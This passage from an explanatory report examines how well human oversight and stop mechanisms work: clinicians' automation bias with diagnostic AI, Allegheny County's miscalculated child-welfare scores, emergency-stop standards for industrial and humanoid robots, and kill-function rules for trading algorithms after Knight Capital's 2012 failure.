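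The AI helped the clinicians without sports-medicine training the most, but it also misled them the most. On average, it corrected each of them 36 times and misled them 4.5 times, compared with 4.4 and 1.6 times for each specialist. The researchers had warned all the clinicians about low-confidence diagnoses, shown them examples of AI mistakes and marked the confidence level in colour. The AI still misled clinicians most often when its confidence was low. All the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so asking staff whether they over-rely on a system is probably not a good way to find out.

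The researchers proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead than to correct. In a simulation, withholding it for 16 of the 200 scans cut the misleading cases from 132 to 77 but also eliminated 27 corrections. Total errors fell from 290 to 265. But the researchers chose the 16 scans using the same readings they tested the idea on, so it might work less well on new patients. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues explored a similar approach in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), for predictions that may be less accurate for certain groups of patients.

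### When researchers plant the errors

Planted errors can have much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the study is better evidence of how strongly advice can sway an expert than of how often it does so in clinics.

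*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of doctors using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

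The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Some doctors may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

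Doctors seem to cope better with the errors a good system makes by itself than with errors planted by researchers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 of those 120 readings (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. However, an AI tends to fail on difficult cases, and a pathologist who would have got the case wrong anyway doesn't count as harmed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in cases that doctors normally get right.

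### Training, explanations and warnings

The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't make them immune, though it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) found that systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Image-based explanations did not prevent this, although they might be expected to help by giving the reviewer something to check.

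Citations can even make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions unaided, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong:

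- when the doctor thought that no source supported the AI, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions;
- when the doctor thought that at least one source did, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Doctors who were already unsure of their answer may have been more inclined to see support in a source, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

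Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of whose recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings.

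The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be quite small. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one worked. Because other AI models run the traffic light, doctors who rely on it are partly trusting those models. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

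### Answering before seeing the advice

A hospital could ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and some evidence supports this. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more susceptible to this when they saw the AI's output early and had little help interpreting it.

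A direct comparison of the two orders was less encouraging. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested 70 US clinicians with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

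Everett and colleagues mostly measured how well people use good advice, because they didn't plant errors in it. Seeing good advice early may help for the same reason that seeing bad advice early hurts. They also found that, in a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI may have been repeating the clinician's ideas, which would make it a poor second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by hiding the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

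Having doctors write down their own answers before they see the AI's doesn't remove automation bias either. The dermatology doctors all did this, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the AI was wrong.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to "screen in", meaning send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject it.

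Later, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. Testing this in an experiment would be unethical, because it would mean deliberately giving screeners wrong scores about real children.

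The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since social workers who investigated the underestimated cases offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range. Cases that should have had a mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated however low the displayed score was.

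The screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They screened out 43% of the cases that had a mandatory label by mistake, but also 34% of all cases with that label. Only this nine-point gap suggests that they could tell a mistaken label from a correct one. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from rejecting labels, and a screener may reasonably worry more about missing an abused child than about an unnecessary visit.

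The screeners were using the scores without always following them, so they did not avoid the errors by ignoring the tool. Among cases whose recalculated scores qualified for a mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% before they had the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%.

The study lacked random assignment. It also counted a score as "wrong" only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. The recalculated score could also be wrong about the child, and the study can't show how often screeners noticed such errors.

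### What the screeners knew

The screeners had information that the model lacked. They knew what the caller had told the hotline, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. If the tool treated a family with six earlier reports as having none, a screener could see all six. The doctors in Pakistan could consult other medical resources, but they worked only from written cases, so they could not question the patient or check older records.

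The screeners had also learned to assess these records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have mattered and ask whether screeners hired later would do as well. Medical Economics raises a similar concern about doctors losing skills as they rely more on AI. If a county never has new screeners assess cases without the score, it may eventually have nobody who can tell when the score is wrong.

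The tool didn't explain its scores either. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault. Screeners might also have relied on the list instead of opening the original records, and so missed more errors. The experiments with explanations and citations make the second possibility quite plausible.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers remove errors by catching wrong outputs but add errors by overruling correct ones. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. If the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong decisions, 40 errors remain. If the reviewer also overrules 2% of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 18 errors, so review reduces the total from 100 to 58.

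If the reviewer instead overrules 10% of the correct decisions, that adds 90 errors. The total is then 130, which is worse than having no reviewer. In general, review lowers total errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrules. With an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 60%, the reviewer can wrongly overrule up to 6.7% of the correct outputs before review does more harm than good.

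| Example, per 1,000 cases | AI errors before review | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overruled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 100 | 60% | 2% | 58 |
| Overconfident reviewer | 100 | 60% | 10% | 130 |
| Careful reviewer, better AI | 20 | 60% | 2% | 28 |
| Knee-scan study | 91 | 67% | 0.7% | 36 |

In the third example, the reviewer has the same skill as in the first, but the AI makes only 20 errors. The reviewer catches 12 of them and adds about 20 new ones. So a reviewer who improves a mediocre system can make a very good one worse.

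The last row comes from the knee study's breakdown of its 8,000 readings. The AI alone would have made about 91 errors per 1,000 readings, the clinicians alone made 128, and the clinicians with the AI made 36. The combination did so well because the clinicians rarely rejected a correct diagnosis from the AI. But Medical Economics describes research in which having a person double-check the AI lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate.

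The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A child-welfare agency might accept 90 unnecessary visits to find 60 children in danger, even though its total errors would go up. It also matters whom the errors affect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, but they found no comparable racial difference in how Allegheny's screeners followed the tool.

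### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He starts from the premise that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's mistakes. If so, an oversight rule creates a false sense of security. Officials worry less about whether the algorithm is accurate or fair because a person will check it, and the agency can avoid accountability when the check fails. The rule then legitimizes a system that the agency should perhaps never have adopted.

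For example, if staff discretion did keep Amsterdam's welfare model outside the EU's ban on decisions based solely on profiling, the city had that legal advantage regardless of how many of the model's mistakes its staff caught.

Green's conclusion depends on his first premise, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. The mammography study supports it strongly. The knee study counts against it, because people caught more than half of the AI's errors. So do the underestimated scores in Allegheny, where screeners responded to many of the mistakes. Green allows that human oversight might be a good compromise if it worked. Even then, it wouldn't answer the objection of Amsterdam's Participation Council that a government shouldn't be scoring people at all.

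It is better to keep the reviewers and find out whether they can do the job than to remove them. Without its screeners, Allegheny County would have turned every wrong score directly into a decision about a family. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible checks, from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training, an item the doctors in Pakistan would have passed.

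Planting errors, as in AESIA's "forced error" mode, would test how well reviewers catch mistakes, but the test needs enough errors to give a precise result. If one reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If ten similar reviewers together catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. The test also needs several hundred correct outputs, because a reviewer who wrongly overrules 2% of them would do so only about twice in 100 cases. Making half of the outputs wrong, as in the trials with doctors, would require fewer cases, but staff might soon learn to distrust every output.

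Before running the test, an agency should decide what result it needs, and it should repeat the test when the AI or the staff change. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the agency could withhold the AI's advice in the kinds of cases where it misleads them. If it keeps showing them the advice in those cases, it should judge the system by the AI's own error rate, as if nobody were checking.

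## Industrial and humanoid robots: the emergency stop

A robot's emergency stop is much easier to measure than a radiologist's vigilance. When someone presses the button, an instrument records how long the robot takes to halt and how far its arm moves. Over several decades, machine safety engineers have defined a safe stop with figures like these, mostly through standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their methods suit a robot arm bolted to the floor but are harder to apply to a robot that has to balance on two legs.

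### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. The table shows how each would stop a robot arm that stacks boxes on pallets.

| Category | What happens | The palletising arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints, and the arm may jerk or stray from its path |
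| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | The arm slows down along its path, halts and then loses power |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | The arm halts and holds the box in mid-air, ready to continue |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, so it has the fewest ways to fail. Category 1 is gentler on a fast, heavy machine, but the motors and their controller must keep working until the machine has stopped. Category 2 is convenient for a short pause, though a fault in the controller could set the arm moving again.

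ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and take priority over every other command. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Someone has to reset the button by hand where it was pressed and then give a separate start command. This rule on return to service is very basic, but it is more specific than anything in NIST's framework or the OECD's principle.

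ISO 13850 also allows the emergency stop only as a supplement to guards and sensors, because a person has to notice the danger and reach the button in time for it to work. Boeing, by contrast, relied on pilots' reactions in its assessment of MCAS to justify a design with less protection.

### How often the stop may fail

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from *a* to *e* by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the stop from working when someone needs it. For example, a relay's contacts might weld together, so pressing the button no longer cuts the power. Nobody gets hurt if a technician finds the fault before anyone has to press the button.

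| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, per |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years of continuous running |
| *b* | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| *c* | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| *d* | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| *e* | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers choose the level based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are near it and whether they could get out of the way. An emergency stop needs at least level *c*, and industrial robots have commonly had level *d*. A company running 1,000 robots around the clock could still have about nine dangerous failures a year at the weaker end of level *d*.

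These rates cover random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out the way a relay does, so the standard instead sets rules for specifying, writing and testing it.

### How far away people must stay

Suppose a wheeled robot crosses a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second, with a scanner that triggers a stop when someone comes too close. The scanner and controller take 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.6 seconds. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and they take the worst case, in which the person is walking straight towards the robot. The required distance is

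*S* = *K*(*t*ᵣ + *t*ᵦ) + *v* *t*ᵣ + ½ *v* *t*ᵦ + *C*,

where *K* is the person's speed, *v* is the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ is the reaction time, *t*ᵦ is the braking time and *C* is an allowance for errors in the scanner's measurements, here 0.3 metres. The parts add up as follows:

- the person walks 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 metres before the robot has stopped;
- the robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 metres before it starts to brake;
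- it travels another ½ × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 metres while braking;
- with the allowance, the total is 2.33 metres.

The scanner must therefore trigger the stop while the person is at least 2.33 metres away. If the robot drove twice as fast and braked equally hard, it would need twice as long to stop, and the distance would rise to 4.94 metres. At the original speed, a slower scanner program that needed another 0.3 seconds to recognise a person would add 0.93 metres.

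The same arithmetic explains why an emergency button is a poor main safeguard. If a colleague needs one second to notice the danger and press the button, the robot and the person get 3.1 metres closer in that second.

### Testing the stop

Engineers test a stop partly by breaking it on purpose, which they call fault injection. A level *d* stop typically has two separate channels, either of which can cut the power. A technician might disconnect one and press the button. The robot should still stop, and the safety controller should detect the fault and prevent the robot from restarting until someone has repaired the fault.

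The technician also measures the stopping time under the worst conditions, such as full speed with the heaviest load and the arm stretched out. The distance calculation uses these results, so a wrong measurement puts the safety zone in the wrong place. For example, if worn brakes lengthen the warehouse robot's braking time from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, the stop must begin when the person is 2.80 metres away, but the scanner still triggers it at 2.33 metres.

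Companies therefore have to repeat the tests. Repeating them also exposes faults in rarely used equipment, where a switch can fail months before anyone needs it. For certain two-channel circuits on guard doors that people seldom open, ISO 14119 requires a test at least once a month at level *e* and once a year at level *d*.

The tests are manageable because engineers keep the stop separate from the software that runs the robot. A small safety controller with a fixed program can cut the power regardless of what the main computer is doing. The manufacturer can replace the software that decides which box to pick up without proving again that the stop button works, but must check whether the new software makes the robot move faster or carry more.

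Keeping the emergency stop separate from the main software is especially useful when that software uses machine learning. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves predictably and safely in everything it does. Machine-learning systems take on the imperfections of their data, and their decisions can be hard to explain. The IET concludes that developers will need other kinds of safety argument, and that engineers have not yet agreed on good practice. A robot maker can avoid much of this problem by keeping AI out of the emergency stop.

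### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it collapse. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. As a rough illustration, if a rigid rod 1.75 metres tall topples, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would bend at the knees and probably fall differently, but it would still endanger someone kneeling beside it to clear a jam.

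Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power goes off, including when the robot loses communication. Staff at the customer's site can also intervene with a handheld control.

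Agility Robotics concluded that even this wasn't enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. This account comes from the company, which is also promoting its next model, but it is more credible because it admits that the stop is insufficient.

A category 1 stop requires the robot to keep its balance until it reaches a stable position, for example by kneeling, so the motors, the balance sensors and the software that coordinates them all become part of the emergency stop. If one of them caused the emergency, the robot may be unable to stop safely. A separate controller can still cut the power after a fixed time, but then the robot falls.

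A maker could instead have the robot stand still and keep balancing. This is a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 doesn't accept as an emergency stop, and it leaves a possibly faulty robot with power in its arms. A category 2 stop might be reasonable when someone walks too close and nothing is wrong with the robot. Barriers are the most dependable solution because they protect people even if the robot falls, as long as they are strong enough and far enough away. They also prevent the robot from working alongside people, which is much of the reason for making it human-shaped.

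Agility Robotics hopes to remove the barriers with the fifth generation of its Digit robot. Digit would use an NVIDIA computing platform to detect people and keep a safe distance from them, which the company calls "cooperative safety". For a humanoid, that distance would have to allow for a fall as well as for braking.

This also makes AI part of the safety function, because the robot can't keep its distance from someone it fails to recognise. The company argues that developers should measure how well the AI performs, identify the causes of its failures and keep monitoring it after deployment. These are sensible principles, but measuring performance could take a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That would take 100 robots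 almost three and a half years of continuous running, and a major software update might mean starting again. In practice developers would have to rely on more than testing, for example by adding a second sensor that works on a different principle.

### A standard in progress

Existing standards don't fully cover these robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. A third standard, for service robots, doesn't apply to factories.

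ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The standard was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, on which national standards bodies could comment. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the standard, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a European version, begun in January 2026.

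The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs. Factories that buy a humanoid in 2028 may therefore have a standard written for it, but families will have to rely on more general rules, even though toddlers are much less likely than warehouse workers to stay outside the safety zone.

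### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian company valued at $39 billion, wants to put humanoid robots in homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued it in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. The company says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

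Gruendel makes several allegations about the emergency stop:

- He alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers or training, or reliable emergency-stop controls, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025).
- He alleges that he pushed for an emergency stop button to protect those employees, and that Figure began the work and then more or less abandoned it, as described in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*.
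- He alleges that he advised senior managers in writing to keep a certified emergency stop, and that Figure fired him days after his most detailed warnings, which also covered the end of the certification work. This comes from a French law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

He also alleges that in impact tests Figure's robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep. If the punch happened as he describes, distance or a barrier would have helped, but an emergency button probably would not have, because a punch is over before anyone can react. Gruendel seems to have favored distance too, since Gizmodo reports that he claims to have urged the chief engineer to take "immediate action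 to distance personnel from the robots".

The two sides also disagree about how Figure viewed his work. Gruendel alleges that he received a raise and a good review in July 2025, about five weeks before his dismissal on 2 September, and that the company then cited a "change in business direction" rather than his performance. Figure had earlier chosen him to lead a new centre for humanoid safety, according to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*. This shows that the company had some confidence in him at the time, but doesn't establish whether his claims about the robots were correct.

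The case may not settle whether Figure's emergency stop was adequate. DDG explains that one of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. He could therefore win without proving that the robots broke any safety rule, and Figure would not have to prove the robots safe to defeat his claim. Stopping times and fault-injection results would be better evidence of whether the emergency stop was adequate than Gruendel's performance reviews.

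### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027. Like the Directive, it requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. This wording suits humanoids fairly well, because kneeling before the power goes off could count as a protective movement, and collapsing onto a worker would clearly be an additional risk.

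The Regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour develops after the sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow it to be corrected at any time. Safety software must also record data about its safety-related decisions, which investigators could use to find out why a robot failed to stop.

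If a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets the provider of a CV-scoring tool assess its own product. A humanoid that learns to recognise people so that it can stop for them would need the independent assessment, but learning to pick up boxes wouldn't by itself require one. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. Such a detector can still miss a person in an unfamiliar uniform, so excluding it would leave out much of the risk.

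On Novanta's timeline, ISO 25785-1 will be published more than a year after the Regulation takes effect. During that gap, anyone selling a walking robot in the EU will have to show, without the standard, that the robot's emergency stop creates no additional risks.

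## Trading algorithms: the mandatory kill function

EU law requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders at once. But stopping a trading algorithm can also create new risks, because the firm may still hold shares it never meant to buy.

The rules apply whether or not the software uses machine learning. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets individual parameters of orders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). This covers both a short program that sells a share whenever its price drops below €50 and a neural network that decides when to sell. Software that only chooses which exchange to send an order to is excluded. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory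 briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has clarified that trading can still be algorithmic if people intervene.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent it to the market as one or more smaller "child" orders. The router failed on 1 August 2012, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

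The failure took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. It didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the customer had all the shares.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
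4. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight didn't require a second person to check.
5. On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg.

Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

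In the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff saw a large position building in one account when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

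Like the 737 MAX crews, Knight's staff could see that something was wrong without knowing what. But they were in a better position than the pilots, because they could have disconnected the router first and diagnosed the fault afterwards.

Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes of trading. This is only a rough guide to the cost of delay, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares. Its positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

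Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013), or roughly what it had lost in 70 seconds.

### The rule Knight was already under

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of it had applied to Knight for a year. The rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

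Knight's compliance department had concluded in 2011 that the company met the rule. Its assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate a control or just check that it existed. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because a drafting error made it certify that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule instead of certifying that Knight complied.

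Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What the EU requires

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific than the American rule. UK regulators also apply it. The table compares its main requirements with what happened at Knight, which traded in the US before the regulation existed.

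| Requirement | What the firm must do | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test algorithms away from live trading, and have a designated person authorise deployment | Knight never retested Power Peg |
| Changes to live systems | Have a designated person review each material change first | Nobody checked the eighth server |
| Order limits | Automatically block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages | A price limit existed but didn't apply to the 212 orders |
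| Repetition limit | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | The router kept filling orders that were already complete |
| Real-time monitoring | Have both the trader and independent risk staff watch, with alerts within five seconds | The monitoring tool sent no alerts |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Knight had no procedure for halting the router |
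| Yearly self-assessment | Validate the systems and controls, and correct any deficiencies | Reviews didn't consider a router malfunction |

Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must also limit how many shares and other instruments the algorithm can trade, how large its positions can get and how many exchanges it can use. This limits the damage a faulty algorithm can do on its first day.

The repetition limit would probably have helped Knight most, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. At Knight's average rate of loss, an alert after five seconds would have come before the firm had lost $1 million. But someone would still have had to read it, and no one read the 97 emails.

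### What the kill function leaves open

*Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA's answer to a question about the rule, explains that firms can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button connected to every system, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all of the firm's orders or any subset of them. To withdraw only a subset, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty algorithm.

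The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. If Knight had used one five minutes after the market opened, it would still have held around $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming it accumulated them at its average rate. Cancelling orders also doesn't necessarily stop a faulty algorithm from sending new ones. The EU regulation therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing any remaining orders and positions.

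Cancelling orders can make a firm's position riskier. Suppose an algorithm buys €10 million of French shares and places an order to sell €10 million of futures, so that a fall in the market won't cost the firm anything. If someone uses the kill function after the purchase but before the sale, the firm is left with the shares without the protection. A 3% fall would then cost it €300,000.

Shutting down an algorithm can also hurt other traders. Many algorithmic firms continuously offer to buy and sell, so a pension fund, for example, can sell shares quickly at a predictable price. If a large firm withdraws all its offers, the fund may have to accept a worse price, and the price change could trigger other firms' automatic limits. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions", and ESMA suggests gradual procedures for this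 reason. An orderly withdrawal resembles a robot's category 1 stop, while the kill function is closer to cutting the power immediately.

ESMA's answer doesn't fully resolve the conflict between immediate and gradual withdrawal. A sensible firm would decide in advance which faults justify each. A router that sends millions of unwanted orders is already disrupting the market, so stopping it abruptly is unlikely to make things worse. An algorithm whose prices are slightly wrong could finish hedging before it stops.

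Trading venues provide a second kill function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Orders can therefore be cancelled even when a fault has disabled the firm's own controls. The venue's kill function doesn't undo completed trades either.

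### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024).

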